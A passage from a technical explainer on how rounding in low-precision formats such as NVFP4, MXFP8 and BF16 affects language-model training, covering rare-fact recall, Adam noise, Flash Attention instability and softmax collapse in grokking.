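- It mixes the numbers in each group of 128 with a random rotation.
- It rounds the results to nearest and computes a correction factor for each block, to undo the average distortion.
- It multiplies the block's scale by that factor and rounds the new scale stochastically.

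The errors average to approximately zero, and the mean squared error is only 0.0094. When Panferov and colleagues rounded only in the backward pass, MS-EDEN consistently gave a lower loss than stochastic rounding. Both methods are unbiased, so the likely reason is MS-EDEN's smaller variance, which suggests that zero-mean gradient noise itself raises the final loss. The full *Quartet II* recipe, which also improves the forward rounding, reduced the loss gap to BF16 by 15 to 25% compared with earlier recipes in models with up to 1.9 billion weights.

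One published method rounds each block twice, with different scales, and keeps the version with the smaller error. This seems harmless but can bring the bias back. Suppose the exact value is 0.8. One scale rounds it to 0 or 1 and the other to 0.5 or 2, in each case with probabilities that make the average 0.8. Always keeping the closer result raises the average to 0.88.

### Clipping in NVFP4

Rounding a block's scale down can also cause a bias, by clipping the largest number in the block. Suppose that number is 6.3. The largest 4-bit magnitude is 6, so the ideal scale is 6.3/6 = 1.05. The closest E4M3 values are 1 and 1.125, so round-to-nearest gives a scale of 1. The chip then stores 6.3 as 6 every time, with an error of −0.3.

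Panferov and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the scale by 17/16 before rounding it. In the example, the scale becomes 1.116, which rounds to 1.125. Dividing 6.3 by 1.125 gives 5.6, which stochastic rounding stores as 6 with probability 0.8 and as 4 otherwise, so the average stays at 5.6. The factor is 17/16 because rounding an E4M3 scale down can increase the scaled numbers by at most that factor.

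Without this margin, the bias is small. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, rounded the same test arrays 2,000 times and found that the bias affected about 3% of the numbers and accounted for at most about 1% of the squared error. On average, it shrank the numbers by 0.3 to 0.6%.

In MXFP4, the bias made up 7 to 12% of the squared error because the format's scales must be powers of two, and rounding a scale down can shrink it by almost half. Hu gives the example of a block whose largest number is 10. A range of 8 clips everything above 8 but represents the smaller numbers twice as finely as a range of 16, which clips nothing. Hu always rounds the scale up for activations and gradients.

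### Counting how often a model must see a fact

Lu and Zhang measured how many times a model had to see a fact before learning it, which none of the large runs did. They trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives six facts about a person, namely their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The people are split evenly into nine groups, whose biographies appear 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. The wording varies between appearances because the six sentences are put in random order and each is based on one of five templates. To test recall, Lu and Zhang gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as a name followed by "was born in", and checked whether the most likely next token was correct.

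In one set of runs, the model trained only on biographies. In the other, biographies of 20,000 people made up 7.2% of a billion tokens, and the rest was web text. The main model had about 29 million weights in the first set and 42 million in the second, because web text needs a larger vocabulary. Only the multiplications inside the transformer's linear layers differed in precision, and all runs had FP32 master weights. The main comparison, between BF16 and NVFP4, used six seeds in each setting.

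Lu and Zhang summarise the difference as an exposure multiplier. If the BF16 model recalls half of the facts it has seen 8 times, and the NVFP4 model needs 12 exposures to recall half, the ratio at that level is 1.5. They compute this ratio at recall levels of 20%, 30% and so on up to 80%, and take the geometric mean. If x(ℓ) is the base-two logarithm of the number of exposures at which recall reaches level ℓ, the multiplier is

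m = 2^Δ, where Δ is the average of x_NVFP4(ℓ) − x_BF16(ℓ) over the levels ℓ.

The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals. "Same tokens" compares the final NVFP4 and BF16 models. "Same loss" compares the final NVFP4 model with the BF16 model from earlier in training, when it had the same validation loss.

| | Biographies only | Biographies in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in final validation loss | 0.5% | 2% |
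| Multiplier, same tokens | 1.32 [1.16, 1.50] | 1.52 [1.35, 1.71] |
| Multiplier, same loss | 1.25 [1.13, 1.38] | 1.22 [1.10, 1.36] |
| Same tokens, both models tested in BF16 | 1.26 [1.11, 1.44] | 1.30 [1.13, 1.50] |
| Same loss, both models tested in BF16 | 1.21 [1.10, 1.34] | 1.11 [0.97, 1.26] |

The multiplier was above 1 for all six seeds in both settings in the first two comparisons. This is a systematic shift in what the models learned, by the definition used here.

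Testing in BF16 matters because an NVFP4 model could have learned a fact and still fail to produce it when its answers are computed in 4 bits. On a logarithmic scale, testing in BF16 removed 15% of the difference for biographies alone and 37% for web text. The rest of the difference must be in the weights.

The comparison at equal loss is less reliable. On web text, it uses a BF16 model that has seen 5 to 6% fewer tokens and hasn't finished lowering its learning rate. Both differences make BF16 look worse and push the multiplier towards 1. The interval for the last entry in the table includes 1, so the models may have learned the same amount at equal loss, but this bias makes the entry weak evidence that they did.

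For biographies alone and the same number of tokens, the multiplier was larger for the coarser format, at 1.61 [1.38, 1.88] for MXFP4 and 1.11 [1.00, 1.22] for FP8.

### Why the average loss hides rare facts

The models learned all facts more slowly in NVFP4, but by the end of training the delay was visible only for some. In the runs on biographies alone, a deficit first appeared for facts seen 256 times, about a fifth of the way into training. As the model caught up on those, the deficit moved to rarer facts. At the end, NVFP4 recall was 11 to 12 percentage points lower for facts seen 2 to 4 times, but within 1 point for facts seen 32 times or more. (On web text learning was slower, and the largest final deficit was 17 points, for facts seen 32 times.)

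The validation loss gives rare facts very little weight. In the runs on biographies alone, the validation text contained each person as often as the training text did. People in each of the nine groups appear twice as often as those in the next rarer group, so people in the most frequent group appear 256 times as often as those in the rarest, and that group accounts for half of all the tokens that state a fact. The three rarest groups contain a third of the facts but only 1.4% of those tokens.

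For facts seen 1 to 4 times, NVFP4 raised the loss by 0.67 to 0.85, which means the probability of the right answer fell by about half. The average loss on facts rose by 0.32 when every fact counts equally, but by only 0.04 when facts are weighted by frequency. Facts seen 1 to 4 times account for only about 0.01 of that 0.04. The template words, which both models predict well, dilute the difference further, and the total loss ends only 0.5% higher.

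Lu and Zhang express this as a formula. Let 𝓛(x) be the loss on a fact whose number of exposures is 2^x, let q(x) be the share of facts with that number, and suppose low precision delays all learning by δ on the logarithmic scale. The loss on facts then rises by

Σ q(x) 2^x [𝓛(x − δ) − 𝓛(x)] / Σ q(x) 2^x.

The factor 2^x favours frequent facts, for which the bracket is close to zero because the model learned them long ago.

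On web text there is a simpler reason. The validation pages don't mention the invented people, so the loss can't directly measure whether the model knows them. A real validation set likewise omits most of the obscure facts in the training corpus. This could reconcile the result with large 4-bit models' good scores on benchmarks, which also average over many questions and don't single out facts the model has rarely seen.

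### How Adam turns zero-mean error into slower learning

Lu and Zhang then rounded the forward and backward passes separately. Rounding only the forward pass gave a multiplier of 1.18 [1.07, 1.30], and rounding only the backward pass gave 1.13 [1.04, 1.21]. Their product, 1.33, accounts for the full effect. Backward rounding raised the validation loss by only 0.1% on average, so a developer looking at the loss would hardly notice it.

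The backward errors are almost zero-mean, so they should leave the average gradient unchanged. But as in the earlier Adam example, they add their variance s² to the average squared gradient v. This raises Adam's divisor from √v to √(v + s²) and shrinks the average step by the factor √(v/(v + s²)).

Take a weight whose average gradient is 0.1 and whose gradient varies between batches with a variance of 0.99, so that v = 0.1² + 0.99 = 1. Let rounding add errors with variance 0.44. Adam's divisor rises from 1 to √1.44 = 1.2, and the average step falls from 0.1η to 0.083η. The table also gives the standard deviation of the step. (Adam averages gradients over several steps, which reduces the random part by the same factor in all three rows.)

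| | Average step | Random part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 0.100η | 0.995η | 0.101 |
| With rounding errors | 0.083η | 0.997η | 0.084 |
| With rounding errors, learning rate raised by 1.2 | 0.100η | 1.196η | 0.084 |

The errors therefore shorten the useful part of the step, as a lower learning rate would, and also lower the step's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the useful part relative to the random part. Raising the learning rate restores the length of the useful part but doesn't improve the ratio.

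To predict an exposure multiplier, Lu and Zhang consider how much one exposure lowers the loss on a fact. If gᵢ is the gradient of that loss with respect to weight i, the exposure moves the weight by −ηgᵢ/√vᵢ on average, which lowers the loss by about ηgᵢ²/√vᵢ. Suppose the model recalls the fact once the total progress passes some threshold. The multiplier is then the ratio of the progress per exposure without and with rounding errors:

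m = Σ gᵢ²/√vᵢ ÷ Σ gᵢ²/√(vᵢ + sᵢ²).

If the error variance is the same fraction r of vᵢ for every weight, m is √(1 + r), or 1.2 for the numbers above. The formula ignores forgetting, interactions between facts, and the signal-to-noise ratio.

The damage also depends on which weights receive the errors. An error variance of 0.01 hardly changes the step of a weight with v = 1, but it raises Adam's divisor by 41% for a weight with v = 0.01. Errors of equal size across all weights should therefore do more damage than errors proportional to the gradients. Rounding in small blocks is closer to the proportional case, because the spacing between representable values depends on the largest number in the block.

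### Testing the explanation with artificial noise

If this explanation is right, any zero-mean noise of the same size should slow learning. Lu and Zhang trained in BF16 and added random noise to the results of the backward multiplications, with the same average size as the NVFP4 errors. When the noise scaled with the largest number in each block, as real rounding errors do, the multiplier was 1.11 [1.03, 1.21], close to the 1.13 for backward rounding. When they spread the noise evenly over each array, the multiplier rose to 1.25 [1.09, 1.44], as the theory suggests. The added noise has mean zero by construction, so rounding bias can't be the cause.

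To separate the two kinds of damage, they computed each gradient twice, with and without noise, and gave Adam's two averages different versions. For this test, they used evenly spread noise twice the size of the NVFP4 errors and trained with eight seeds.

When only v received the noisy gradient, the steps should become shorter but not noisier. Lu and Zhang's formula predicted in advance that this would be equivalent to dividing the learning rate by 1.356. The multiplier was 1.02 [0.93, 1.13] compared with BF16 runs at that lower learning rate, so the prediction held. Compared with BF16 at the normal rate, it was only 1.10 [0.99, 1.22] at the end of training, because the disadvantage of a lower learning rate shrank as training went on.

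When both averages received the noisy gradient, as in ordinary training, the multiplier was 1.33 [1.15, 1.53]. That is 1.21 [1.05, 1.39] times the value with noise in v alone. On a logarithmic scale, noise in the update itself therefore accounts for about two thirds of the multiplier, although the uncertainty is large (38 to 91%). That contribution didn't fade as the learning rate fell to zero.

The quadratic loss from the first section shows how this could happen. A smaller step only makes the weight take longer to reach the minimum, but extra noise in the update makes the weight fluctuate more widely around the minimum for as long as training continues. Lu and Zhang describe the link from these fluctuations to forgotten facts as heuristic.

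When only m, the average that sets the direction of Adam's update, received the noisy gradient, the multiplier was 1.06 at the NVFP4 noise level. At twice that level, six of eight runs diverged. Subtracting the known error variance from Adam's divisor is therefore not a safe remedy, because the larger steps it produces also amplify the noise.

The explanation failed one test, which used twice the normal learning rate. Noise in v no longer had the same effect as a lower learning rate, and the multiplier relative to the matching BF16 runs was 1.66 [1.33, 2.07] instead of 1. Lu and Zhang suggest that the output layer may be responsible, since it received no artificial noise and kept its full learning rate, but they didn't test this.

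### Raising the learning rate

If shorter steps were the only cause, a higher learning rate would solve the problem. Lu and Zhang tested this for NVFP4 by raising the learning rate by a factor of 1.199, as given by the formula. On that assumption, they predicted that the multiplier would fall to 0.76 times its old value, but it stayed at 0.99 times [0.87, 1.13]. For the artificial noise, they raised the learning rate by a factor of 1.356, and the multiplier changed by a factor of 1.08 [0.95, 1.24] instead of the predicted 0.75. They had fixed the predictions and the criteria before the runs.

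This rules out shorter steps as the only cause, but it doesn't prove that the signal-to-noise ratio explains the rest. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 1.356 also harmed the BF16 runs, increasing the number of exposures they needed by a factor of 1.20 [1.08, 1.35]. Damage unrelated to rounding may therefore have cancelled some of the benefit of longer steps.

A poorly chosen learning rate doesn't explain the original result either. Of the three rates tested, the same one gave the best recall of rare facts in both formats. With that rate and three new seeds, the multiplier was 1.27 [1.02, 1.58].

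The formula for step length ranks different kinds of rounding and noise well. Lu and Zhang computed it for 17 configurations using only gradients from finished BF16 models, without fitting it to any measured multiplier, and its rank correlation with the measured values was 0.96. But the formula omits what seems to be the largest source of damage, and it underestimates most of the smaller multipliers (1.20 instead of 1.32 for NVFP4). It may rank the configurations well simply because the damage it covers and the damage it omits both grow with the ratio of error variance to gradient variance. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing recipes with little compute than as evidence for the mechanism.

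### Remedies that help the loss more than recall

Lu and Zhang also tested whether known improvements to 4-bit training restore the learning of facts. The main one, a version of NVIDIA's recipe, keeps two of the eight transformer blocks in BF16 and uses stochastic rounding only for gradients. It also gives each 16 × 16 square of weights one scale, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. The table shows how much each improvement reduced the loss gap and the increase in exposures needed to learn a fact (on a logarithmic scale) in the runs trained only on biographies.

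| Remedy | Loss gap removed | Exposure cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's recipe, adapted | 60% [29, 79] | 42% [26, 56] |
| The same with an FP8 backward pass | 58% [29, 131] | 46% [32, 65] |
| BF16 for the last 20% of training | 46% [31, 105] | 35% [23, 53] |
| FP8 backward pass only | 39% [8, 67] | 25% [−56, 70] |

In every row, loss recovers more than recall does. The difference is statistically clear only for the adapted recipe (18 percentage points [2, 29]) and the switch to BF16 (11 points [3, 29]). On web text, the adapted recipe reduced the loss gap from 1.96% to 1.15%, but the multiplier fell only from 1.48 to 1.41. The web-text comparison has only three seeds, so the share of the exposure penalty removed is very uncertain (12% [−75, 45]).

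The switch to BF16 late in training hints at how 4-bit training causes the deficit. Among facts seen at most eight times, those the model had seen only before the switch kept their full deficit. Facts that appeared only after the switch kept 54% [36, 70] of theirs, even though the model learned them entirely in BF16. Noise in the current update can't explain this. Lu and Zhang suggest that 4-bit training may delay the formation of the shared circuits a model uses to store and recall facts of any kind. If so, 4-bit training doesn't just slow progress on each fact, as their formula assumes.

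### Biased errors and larger models

The experiments with artificial noise explain the harm from backward rounding, but full NVFP4 training also rounds the forward pass, and those errors don't average to zero in the gradient. Lu and Zhang computed the gradient error on 32 different batches and divided the square of the average error by the average squared error. For pure noise, this ratio should be about 1/32, or 0.03. It was 0.03 for backward rounding alone, 0.80 for full NVFP4 and 0.94 for MXFP4.

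Most of the gradient error in full NVFP4 training is therefore the same from one batch to the next. Some of this consistency may come from measuring the error on weights trained in BF16, since a model trained in NVFP4 could have adapted to its own forward rounding. Even so, the two-thirds share attributed to noise in the update may not apply to a full NVFP4 run, because it comes from artificial zero-mean noise at twice the normal size.

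Forward errors can have this effect even when they are unbiased where they arise. When Lu and Zhang added zero-mean noise to the forward multiplications and kept the backward pass in BF16, the multiplier was 1.19 [1.08, 1.31], about the same as for forward rounding. The resulting gradient error was still strongly biased, with a ratio of 0.79, because the rest of the network had turned the zero-mean noise into a consistent error, as one would expect from curved functions.

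The size of the multiplier in the models that companies train is unknown. Lu and Zhang's largest model has 97 million weights, over a hundred times fewer than NVIDIA's, and gave a multiplier of 1.30 [1.17, 1.45] for biographies alone. At equal loss, the multiplier for this model rose from 1.05 to 1.22 as they increased the training text from 0.67 to 2.3 tokens per weight. They added more people at the same time, so the reason for the rise is unclear. The 40M model showed no such trend.

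All the runs emulated 4-bit arithmetic on a chip that multiplied the rounded numbers in FP32. They all used the same optimiser, AdamW (Adam with a term that shrinks the weights), and the same order of training text. The work is a preprint that nobody has replicated yet. It gives BF16's largest relative rounding error as 2^-9 instead of 2^-8, but this doesn't affect the results, because the typical NVFP4 error of 14% is still about 35 times the correct value.

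If the multiplier carries over to large models, the speed of 4-bit training would only partly make up for it. A developer could use the saved time to train on more text, but this helps the model learn a rare fact only if the extra text mentions that fact again. Lu and Zhang suggest showing the model fact-rich text about m times as often, though they haven't tested how this would affect its other abilities.

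## Rounding errors that share a sign in attention and normalisation

Round-to-nearest errors average out only over varied inputs. When the inputs have a pattern, the errors can share a sign and push the weights the same way at every step. Researchers have linked two kinds of training failure to such errors, one in attention and one in normalisation.

### When errors cancel and when they add up

In the earlier example, adding 0.001 to a BF16 weight a thousand times left it at 1, because every addition had the same error of −0.001. If the updates alternate between +0.001 and −0.001, each addition is still off by 0.001, but the errors cancel and the weight correctly ends at 1.

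Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro (2026), in *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*, found a similar contrast in DistilGPT-2, a six-block version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They rounded every operation in one part of the network to a few significant bits, using either round-to-nearest or stochastic rounding. The model was already trained and they only measured its predictions, so the study shows how rounding errors combine but not how they affect learning. The table gives the perplexity with six significant bits (BF16 has eight, counting the leading 1). The perplexity without the extra rounding was 62.5.

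| Part rounded | Inputs | Terms per sum | Round-to-nearest | Stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last matrix of each feed-forward layer | mostly positive | 3,072 | 79.6 | 66.2 |
| Output layer | centred on zero | 768 | 519 | 5,054 |

The inputs to the feed-forward matrix come from an activation function, GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17. With these one-sided inputs, round-to-nearest errors tended to align, and stochastic rounding did better. The inputs to the output layer come from a normalisation step that centres them on zero. There, round-to-nearest errors largely cancelled, and stochastic rounding only added noise.

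The feed-forward sums are also four times as long, so the two parts differ in more than the sign of their inputs. The experiment also rounded after every addition, whereas GPUs usually keep the running total in FP32. Even so, with eight bits, round-to-nearest in the feed-forward matrix raised the loss by only 0.007.

### A BF16 run that fails after thousands of steps

A small bias can do far more damage in training, where it can repeat at every step. For over two years, users of the training program nanoGPT had reported that GPT-2 runs in BF16 went well for several thousand steps before the loss exploded. These runs used Flash Attention, a memory-saving way to compute attention. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced one of the failures in a 12-layer model and recorded the order of its training data so that every later run used the same batches.

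In attention, each token's output is a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token up to that point. The weights are computed from scores for how relevant those tokens are. Standard attention stores a weight for every pair of tokens, which takes memory proportional to the square of the text's length. Flash Attention works through the text in blocks and never stores all the weights at once.

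If a token's scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, and the largest is m, the program computes

pⱼ = e^(sⱼ − m).

Subtracting m keeps the exponentials from getting too large and makes the weight of the top-scoring token exactly e⁰ = 1. The program then adds up the products pⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a value, and divides by the sum of the pⱼ to get the output O.

The backward pass of Flash Attention uses O again. If dO is the gradient of the loss with respect to O, the program computes one number for each token,

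δ = Σₖ dOₖOₖ,

where the sum runs over the entries of the output vector. It subtracts δ when calculating the gradient of every score of that token, so an error in δ affects all of them.

Qiu and Yao found the source of the failure by changing one part of the computation at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the whole text as one block | loss still explodes |
| Use Flash Attention only in layer 2 | loss still explodes |
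| Use standard attention only in layer 2 | stable |
| Calculate δ by an equivalent formula without O | stable |
| Compute O in FP32 | stable |
| Compute O in FP32 for only six of the attention heads | stable |
| Compute only the sum of the products pⱼvⱼ in FP32 | stable |

Each layer of this model had twelve attention heads, which are attention calculations that run side by side. The failure therefore depended on rounding in one sum, in a few heads of one layer.

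### One addition, bit by bit

The trouble arises when two or more tokens tie for the highest score. Their weights are both exactly 1, so their products are simply the BF16 values themselves. Suppose these are −2.34375 and −2.359375. (These two values are made up, but the total below matches one that Qiu and Yao work through.) In binary they are −1.0010110 × 2 and −1.0010111 × 2. The chip adds them in FP32:

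1.0010110 + 1.0010111 = 10.0101101.

The result has two digits before the point, so the chip shifts it one place to the right and raises the exponent by one. This gives −1.00101101 × 4, or −4.703125. That number has eight fraction bits, but BF16 stores only seven.

It lies exactly halfway between the BF16 numbers −4.6875 (−1.0010110 × 4) and −4.71875 (−1.0010111 × 4). In a tie, the usual rule is to choose the number whose last bit is 0, which here is −4.6875. Over many sums, such ties would round up and down about equally often.

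But the total also includes small contributions from the other tokens. The values in the output feature that Qiu and Yao examined were mostly negative, so these contributions tend to be negative too. If they add up to −0.00087, the total is −4.70399. That is just past the midpoint, so it rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148.

If the two large values had added up to −4.6875, which BF16 can represent, rounding would have removed the small contributions and caused an error of only +0.0009. If both cases are equally common, the average error is about −0.007, almost a quarter of the spacing. The errors in the two cases would balance if the small contributions were equally likely to be anything up to half the spacing. This is roughly what happens when no weight is exactly 1, because the products then have many varied digits after the seventh.

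### From a rounding error to an exploding loss

The error in O was negative on average, and dO was also negative in the same features. Their product is positive, so δ was too large.

Qiu and Yao then worked out how this affects the query matrix, which transforms each token's input into the vector used to score the other tokens:

exact gradient − BF16 gradient = α Σᵢ (error in δᵢ) Rᵢ.

The sum runs over the tokens, α is a fixed positive number, and Rᵢ is a matrix that depends on the token's input and the tokens it attends to. The matrices Rᵢ were very similar across tokens and training steps. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, the errors would have largely cancelled even with a biased δ. Qiu and Yao also found that the errors in δ added up to a positive number over steps 6,580 to 6,680, shortly before the failure.

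The BF16 gradient was therefore missing a small multiple of roughly the same matrix R at each step. Since training subtracts the gradient, the error added a small multiple of R to the weights each time. The query matrix's largest singular value grew abnormally, the activations grew with it, and the loss exploded. Ties for the highest score also became more frequent before the explosion, which would have produced more biased sums.

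To test this explanation, Qiu and Yao changed how the program computes the weights when scores tie for highest. If the highest score m is positive, the program subtracts βm instead of m, with β between 2 and 8. If m is negative, it subtracts nothing. With m = 2 and β = 7, for example, the tied weights become e^(−12) instead of 1. In exact arithmetic this doesn't affect the output, because the final division cancels the change. With β = 7, the run that had failed was stable.

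Subtracting a fixed extra amount from every score would not have worked. Subtracting 1 more, for example, would make each top weight e^(−1) = 0.3679, which BF16 always stores as 0.3672, so one consistent error would replace another. Applying the new rule when there is no tie could also make the program divide by zero, because a single very high score could turn every weight into zero.

The modified rule is better evidence of bias than the FP32 experiments, because switching to FP32 makes the errors much smaller as well as less biased. The modified rule keeps BF16 and mainly removes the pattern that makes the errors share a sign. Rounding the same sum stochastically would be an even more direct test. Qiu and Yao report consistent findings on chips from NVIDIA and Huawei, but they studied one failure in one small model.

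### Microscaling formats and normalisation weights

MXFP8 and MXFP6 use the same shared power-of-two scales as MXFP4, but with 8 and 6 bits per number. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025) trained nearly a thousand language models with about 20 million to 1.7 billion weights to compare these formats with BF16. They used two versions of each format (E4M3 and E5M2 for MXFP8, E3M2 and E2M3 for MXFP6) and rounded weights and activations in both the forward and backward passes.

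The BF16 runs all converged. In a summary of the work under the same title, Anand and Su (2025) report that every low-precision combination eventually became unstable, especially in larger models trained for longer. The gradients usually grew gradually before the loss rose sharply, and these runs never recovered.

To find the cause, Su and colleagues built a small network that learns to imitate another, fixed network on random inputs. It has a transformer's normalisation and feed-forward layers but no attention. They trained it in FP32, then again in a microscaling format from the same initial weights and on the same data. All formats were stable at learning rates of 0.0001 or less. At 0.0005, two FP32 runs and six MXFP8 runs became unstable, and at 0.001 every format had failures. So a high learning rate can cause instability even in FP32, but low precision makes it more likely.

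Su and colleagues traced part of the problem to layer normalisation, which gives a layer's activations a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then multiplies each by a learned weight. These weights often stay close together. The paper's example is a block that includes 0.897, 0.896, 0.884, 0.885 and 0.904. In MXFP8 E4M3 the shared scale for this block is 2^-9, so the scaled weights lie between 452 and 463. (The paper prints the scale as 2^-8, but the overflow it describes requires 2^-9.) The largest E4M3 number is 448, so the computer stores all five weights as 448, which represents 0.875. This erases the differences between them and makes each weight 1 to 3% too small.

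They tried raising the shared exponent by one to avoid the overflow, but this didn't prevent the instability. These five weights would still all round to 0.875, because their scaled values would lie between 226 and 232, and the nearest E4M3 number is 224, which again represents 0.875. With three fraction bits, the representable numbers near 0.9 are 0.0625 apart, which is too coarse to distinguish the weights even without overflow.

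In the small network, nearly all the normalisation weights in the first layer sometimes ended up at the largest value. In the language models, the share of weights at that value depended on the layer. About 1% of activations in the small network and 0.5% in the language models were also stored at the largest value.

To see which errors mattered, Su and colleagues took a run that was stable in FP32 but diverged in MXFP8 at about step 5,090. They restarted it from step 4,500 or 5,080 with one change each time.

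| Change | From step 4,500 | From step 5,080 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout | prevents divergence | delays it |
| No rounding in the backward pass | prevents divergence | delays it |
| BF16 activations in both passes | delays it considerably | delays it |
| No rounding of normalisation weights | delays it | delays it |
| Shared exponent raised by one | does not prevent it | does not prevent it |

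Rounding the normalisation weights contributes to the instability but can't be the only cause, because the run still diverged when they weren't rounded. Rounding them in the forward pass alone wasn't enough to cause divergence, since the run didn't diverge after step 4,500 when only the backward pass was exact.

Su and colleagues conclude that a growing bias in the gradient causes the divergence. As evidence, they compared the gradients of the FP32 and MXFP8 runs at each step. The difference grew to about twice the length of the FP32 gradient, and the directions became almost unrelated. But by then the runs also had different weights, so this comparison mixes rounding errors with the ordinary drift between two training runs. Two unrelated gradients of equal length would already differ by 1.4 times that length. The errors in the normalisation weights clearly share a sign, but it is less certain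 that bias, and not just the size of the errors, made training diverge.

The two most successful changes also stabilised the language models. With MXFP8 E4M3 weights and BF16 activations, the validation loss was within 0.002 of BF16 for seven models with 160 to 540 million parameters. When both weights and activations were rounded to E4M3, but only in the forward pass, it was within 0.005. These runs emulated the formats in software, so they may miss errors specific to real chips. NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe avoids the problem with normalisation weights by keeping normalisation in 16 or 32 bits.

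### Could a weaker bias go unnoticed?

Qiu and Yao's case is strong evidence that round-to-nearest can push weights in a consistent direction. But people looked for the cause only because training failed, and a weaker push could be much harder to detect.

Take the quadratic loss from the first section, with curvature a and its minimum at θ, and suppose rounding makes every gradient too small by b. The update is then

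wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η[a(wₜ − θ) − b].

The weight settles at θ + b/a regardless of the learning rate, and the loss ends b²/(2a) above its minimum. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, the weight shifts by 0.01, but the loss rises by only 0.00005. In a direction where the loss is flat, no gradient opposes the push, and the weight moves by ηb at every step.

Qiu and Yao's failing run used no weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step. With weight decay, the growth along R might have stopped once the shrinking balanced the push. Training would then have looked normal, but the query matrix would still have contained too much of R.

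Qiu and Yao also found both conditions, similar matrices R and tied top scores, in a successfully trained model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, when they ran it on a short sentence. They don't claim that the model would fail in BF16, and the test doesn't show whether its rounding errors were biased. They also cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which about 10% of GPT-2 runs diverged in BF16 and none did in TF32, a format with three more fraction bits. Su and colleagues, however, describe the same study as a comparison of FP8 and BF16. If biased rounding errors contributed to the divergence, they may also have affected some of the runs that finished.

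A consistent error can also fail to show up in a model's predictions. In DistilGPT-2, much of the drift caused by round-to-nearest in the feed-forward layers shifted the scores of all possible next tokens by about the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities nearly unchanged.

Lu and Zhang measure bias in NVFP4 gradients by averaging the error over many batches. The same method could reveal a weak bias in BF16. A researcher could apply it to saved weights from a healthy run, with FP32 gradients as the reference. This avoids comparing runs whose weights have already diverged.

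One could test whether the bias changes the trained model by training with several seeds, using both the original attention code and Qiu and Yao's modified version. The two versions give the same results in exact arithmetic, so a consistent difference in the final query matrices would have to come from rounding.

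## When rounding produces an exact zero

When a network is very confident of a correct answer, rounding can set the gradient for that answer to exactly zero. This is a more drastic effect than the attention errors in the previous section, which were smaller than the spacing between BF16 numbers. In small networks that have memorised their training data, a zero gradient can determine whether they go on to learn the underlying rule.

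### How a correct answer loses its gradient

The last layer of a classifier gives every possible answer a score, called a logit. A language model does the same for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

qₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log qₜ, where qₜ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer t. Its gradient is qₜ − 1 for the correct answer's logit and qₖ for the logit of each other answer k. These gradients sum to zero, so training raises the correct logit by as much as it lowers the others combined.

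The margin m is the correct logit minus the logarithm of Σ e^(zⱼ) over the wrong answers. With a single competitor, it is just the gap between the two logits. In terms of m,

qₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and loss = log(1 + e^(−m)).

To calculate either one, the computer adds e^(−m) to 1. The sum rounds to 1 if e^(−m) is less than half the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) derives from this that, in a format with b significant bits, the sum rounds to 1 when m exceeds b ln 2. This threshold is about 5.5 in BF16, 16.6 in FP32 and 36.7 in FP64.

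*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is correct. If the softmax sum is scaled so that the correct answer contributes 1, each wrong answer contributes e^(−18), or 1.5 × 10^-8. Together the wrong answers add 3.0 × 10^-8, which is so small that the sum rounds to 1 in FP32.

| | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Sum of all three |
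|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −3.0 × 10^-8 | 1.5 × 10^-8 | 0 |
| FP32 gradient | 0 | 1.5 × 10^-8 | 3.0 × 10^-8 |

FP32 can store numbers this small, so it keeps the gradients for the wrong answers. Only the correct answer's gradient rounds to zero, because the usual formula adds 1 and then subtracts it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls this Softmax Collapse. The error is biased because it always has the same sign.

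### Networks that memorise and never generalise

Sometimes a network memorises its training data and only much later, often suddenly, starts to answer new examples correctly, which is called grokking. A standard task for studying it is addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around as on a clock, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and is tested on the rest. Grokking usually requires weight decay, and it was unclear why.

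Prieto and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and a plain network with two hidden layers of 200 units, both without weight decay, and counted how many training examples had collapsed at each point in training. With enough training data, the plain network began to generalise but stopped when collapse set in. It stopped earliest when they calculated the softmax in FP16, later in FP32 and latest in FP64. When they trained on only 40% of the pairs, collapse came before any progress on new examples, even in FP64.

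The margins keep growing because a network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by scaling up its logits. Doubling logits of 2 and 0 to 4 and 0 reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.018 without changing the answer. Prieto and colleagues found that, after memorisation, the updates to the output layer pointed almost entirely in the direction that scales up the logits. Weight decay counteracts this growth, which would explain why grokking usually requires it. When an optimiser removed the part of the gradient pointing along the existing weights, the networks generalised almost without delay.

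Prieto and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the softmax with x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. This function, StableMax, changes slowly enough that rounding doesn't erase the small terms. With StableMax and no weight decay, the plain network learned three tasks on which it had stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax. But StableMax changes the loss function, so it could help for reasons unrelated to rounding.

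In another test, multiplying the correct logits of a generalising network by zero from epoch 6,000 onwards removed the gradient for the correct answers, and learning stopped. But this also changed the probabilities of the wrong answers, so it doesn't exactly reproduce the rounding error. The comparison between FP32 and FP64 is stronger evidence because only the precision changed.

### Slingshots

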